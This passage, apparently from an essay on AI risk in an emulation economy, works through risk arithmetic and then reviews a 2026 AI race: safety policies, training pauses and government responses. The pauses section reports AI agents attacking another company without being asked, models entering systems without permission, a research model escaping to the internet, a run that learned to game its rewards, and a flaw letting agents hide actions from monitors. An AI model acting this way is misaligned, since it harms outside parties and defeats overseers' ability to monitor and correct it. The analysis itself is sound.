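General caution also has to last. In his review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan raised this problem about a different danger, that emulations might seize humanity's wealth. He supposed that each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, and put the chance per calendar year at around 40 per cent. If the chance per generation is p and there are n generations, the chance that it happens at least once is

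1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Caplan didn't state the number of generations, but 100 gives 39 per cent. If a generation takes 30 years, emulations would have to run at 3,000 times human speed to fit 100 generations into a calendar year.

| Speed and length of a generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance within one year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 times human speed, 30 years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
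| 1,000 times human speed, 30 years | 33 | 15% | 28% |
| 1,000 times human speed, 100-year careers | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Caplan's assumption therefore gives 15 per cent a year at the speed Hanson takes as typical. Hanson replied only that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. After they debated the question publicly later in 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30 per cent. Spread over 33 generations, 30 per cent is about 1.1 per cent a generation.

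The same arithmetic applies to the chance that someone builds de novo AI, but the problem is worse in one respect because many groups could each do it alone. Suppose 100 groups each have only a one in 1,000 chance of building it in a generation. The chance that at least one does is 9.5 per cent in the first generation and 96 per cent over the 33 generations in a calendar year. To keep the risk for the year down to 10 per cent, each group's chance per generation would have to be about one in 31,000.

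Both calculations assume that the risk stays the same and that each generation and group decides independently. Caplan expects the risk to humans to rise as emulations develop a separate identity and their own social networks. The risk of AI would probably rise too, since each generation would inherit the previous one's research. If the chance per generation started at 0.5 per cent and grew by a tenth with every generation, the total over 33 generations would be about 68 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if it stayed constant.

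But copying could make the risk add up more slowly. If the same few cautious people ran every laboratory, and their employers regularly replaced them with copies from the same saved state, later generations would mostly repeat the first one's decision. The risk also adds up more slowly if we don't know what emulations would be like. Suppose there is a three in four chance that their society would never take the step, and a one in four chance that it has a 2 per cent risk per generation. The average risk per generation is still 0.5 per cent, but the total comes to 12 per cent over 33 generations and 22 per cent over 100. After 100 safe generations, the chance that theirs was the riskier kind of society would have fallen from 25 to 4 per cent.

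Subjective time may also be the wrong measure. A generation that wants to build an AI needs computers and experiments, and if these are scarce, 33 generations have to share one calendar year's supply. If the economy had enough large computers for only five serious attempts a year, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the yearly risk would be about 2.5 per cent, however fast the emulations ran.

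## Do firms and states in today's AI race slow down when they see danger?

The AI race of 2026 is the closest observable case to emulations choosing between speed and safety. The people making that choice now are much like the ones a clan would copy. Emulations would begin with human judgement and habits, and they would work in firms and states that compete for money and power. Today's race resembles a restrained world more than a hard-AI world, because its leading developers believe they are close to success. The evidence is limited, because most of it comes from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, through their own announcements, and nearly all of it comes from a single year.

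### A pledge with conditions

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to do the latter on its own. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful one stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic weakened its promise because of what rivals might do, and acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

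An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes two situations in which the company will still delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. When a rival is close behind and taking few precautions, neither condition holds and the appendix requires no delay. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a front-runner that knows its rivals' strength takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, but it kept an appendix on competitors.

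When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, safeguards that one company might be unable to build, and tests with unclear results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. An emulation economy would make that problem worse, because AI research would speed up but living cells wouldn't grow any faster.

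### Seven stops in one year

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work in 2026. Most of the stops affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

| When | Company | What it stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | One training run, which it took back to an earlier point | The model was learning to game its rewards | Three days of training lost |
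| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks | Faulty tasks arrived faster than staff could fix them | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | An incident in July | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same incident, and signs of danger in a new model | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks | Incidents involving its own models | Several weeks |
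| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model's unplanned internet access | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | No incident, according to its chief executive | At least six weeks |

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a security test without being asked to. Anthropic then found that its own models had entered real computer systems without permission in three tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring its models added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power they used.

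On 7 August, OpenAI also slowed work on a model called Astra, which had played no part in the July incident, because early results from its own tests suggested the model might be dangerously good at breaking into computers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, but OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).

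The delay may have made Astra safer. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack surrounding systems when they couldn't easily solve a task. The previous model tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits much of the improvement to research that began long before the delay, so it is unclear how much the delay itself helped. Less than three weeks after the release, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training again. During this second pause, OpenAI set agents to attack its research systems, and they found unknown flaws that let them escape. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

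Four of the seven stops followed an incident outside the company's own training. The February and April stops show that Anthropic could act on faults it found itself, but neither halted all its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a security drive in April, for which it reassigned about 150 product engineers and paused most new product features. The November delay was larger, and although no incident prompted it, it followed a summer of incidents. Anthropic therefore began to restrain work on a whole model only after something had visibly gone wrong.

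One reason is that tests before release are unreliable. After studying its summer incidents, Anthropic reported that its audits had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. A company that wants to be careful but relies on such audits may still first learn of the danger from an accident.

No company publicly made its own stop depend on a rival's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, four days after Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need one if it followed the safeguards in its own report. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed pauses too. But both companies were well placed to stop for a few weeks. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks others will find it hard to catch up with them. If so, each had only one close rival, and that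 rival was dealing with similar trouble. Seven stops by two companies can't show whether either would have paused with five rivals close behind.

Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. In October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

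### Companies ask for limits and governments decline

In the summer, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for developers to coordinate their pace. On 12 September, the company's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

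His plan has three steps, and Anthropic took only one on its own, promising to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The other two are common limits among companies in democratic countries, which he thought would need government support, and an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise about evaluators and said companies could begin without new legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

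Critics pointed to the companies' financial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said large developers could absorb the cost of the proposed rules while small ones couldn't. A leader does gain if everyone must slow down together, so a sincere call for a slowdown would look the same as a self-interested one. Other decisions are harder to explain by profit. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic announced its November delay 11 days after its own share sale, when it no longer needed to impress buyers but had also already raised the money.

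Governments showed less restraint than the companies. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. On 29 September the leading American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that there were still no new laws by the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

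In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research projects would continue and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security still wasn't good enough in January. Amodei also proposed letting the government block training or releases, and making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

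Only voluntary measures had followed by early December. The companies in the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were also planning a standards body without government oversight.

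Fear of slower economic growth can't fully explain why governments refused. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, modelled one economy where AI could replace workers and another where it could only assist them. The first grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, though a few simulations gave far larger gaps. If two states started with equal output and their growth rates differed by that average, the faster one would need about 24 years to reach 71 per cent of their combined output. In Shulman's scenario, where one economy doubles every four weeks and the other every five, it would take six months. Governments that won't slow down when they have decades to adjust would probably be even less willing to do so in an emulation economy.

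### How far the comparison holds

The AI field already grows about as fast as an emulation economy plausibly would. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort roughly triples each year, which means it doubles about every 7.6 months. The table shows how much a rival would grow during pauses of the lengths companies have tried or proposed.

| Pause | Research effort tripling yearly, as in the 2020s | Economy doubling every year | Economy doubling every month | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
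|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 3% | 2% | 28% | 30 years |
| 2 weeks | 4% | 3% | 38% | 38 years |
| 6 weeks | 13% | 8% | 160% | 115 years |
| 90 days | 31% | 19% | 680% | 246 years |

If an emulation economy doubled once a year, a pause would set a firm back less than it does now. How AI companies behave today is therefore fair evidence for how firms would behave in that economy, but not in one that doubled every month.

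Today's companies can also draw on investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, while Hanson expects emulation firms to have low mark-ups and little money to spare. If monitoring meant that a firm needed 20 per cent more hardware for all its work, each machine in the earlier example would earn $1.67 an hour instead of $2. After paying for energy and cooling, the firm would have 67 cents left for growth instead of a dollar. A rival that skipped the monitoring would grow 50 per cent faster.

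Safety work in 2026 takes people away from other work, and in November Anthropic was moving more than a hundred additional employees to it. An emulation firm could instead copy its safety engineers and pay only for the copies' hardware. In the spring, Anthropic's reviewers couldn't keep up with the faulty training tasks its monitors flagged, and copying reviewers could have solved that. But some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and their copies would tend to make the same mistake.

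Copying would also make it easier to ignore an employee who objected. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning of the danger to humanity, and within days several industry leaders called for slower progress. Amodei gave other reasons for his essay, so the resignation may have had little to do with it. An emulation firm could restore such a researcher from an earlier copy, and if it controlled her hardware, it might also stop her from speaking to the press.

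OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to decide whether a serious alert is false before they should stop the activity. Emulated staff running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those 30 minutes as about three weeks. They could also do the two years of extra thinking that Amodei wants in less than 18 hours, though experiments on the models would take longer. The eleven weeks that passed without a new law would feel like about 210 years to them, so emulations would depend even more than today's companies on whatever limits they could agree among themselves.

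Serious restraint has mostly followed accidents, so the time between a mild accident and a disastrous one matters. In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the July incident might be able to do damage across the whole internet. At the 32-fold pace of the small secret group in the earlier example, 6 to 12 months would shrink to 6 to 11 days. Emulated engineers would still have at least 16 subjective years to respond, but a government of biological humans might have only just heard about the first accident by then.

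The July incident was hard to keep quiet because it harmed another company, and OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Accidents in an emulation economy would also harm outsiders, and emulated journalists could report them within minutes. The public that could put pressure on firms would consist mostly of emulations, many of them copies of the people who ran the firms. A clan that shared in the profits might keep an accident quiet to protect its reputation, while rival clans would have strong reason to publicise it.

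**Workers who stand to be replaced.** Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this account and said Anthropic had delayed some releases, but neither company stopped developing AI altogether. These employees objected to the danger of the models. An emulation would have a stronger reason to resist than anyone in today's race, because her wages pay for the hardware she runs on and she could die if she lost her job to AI.
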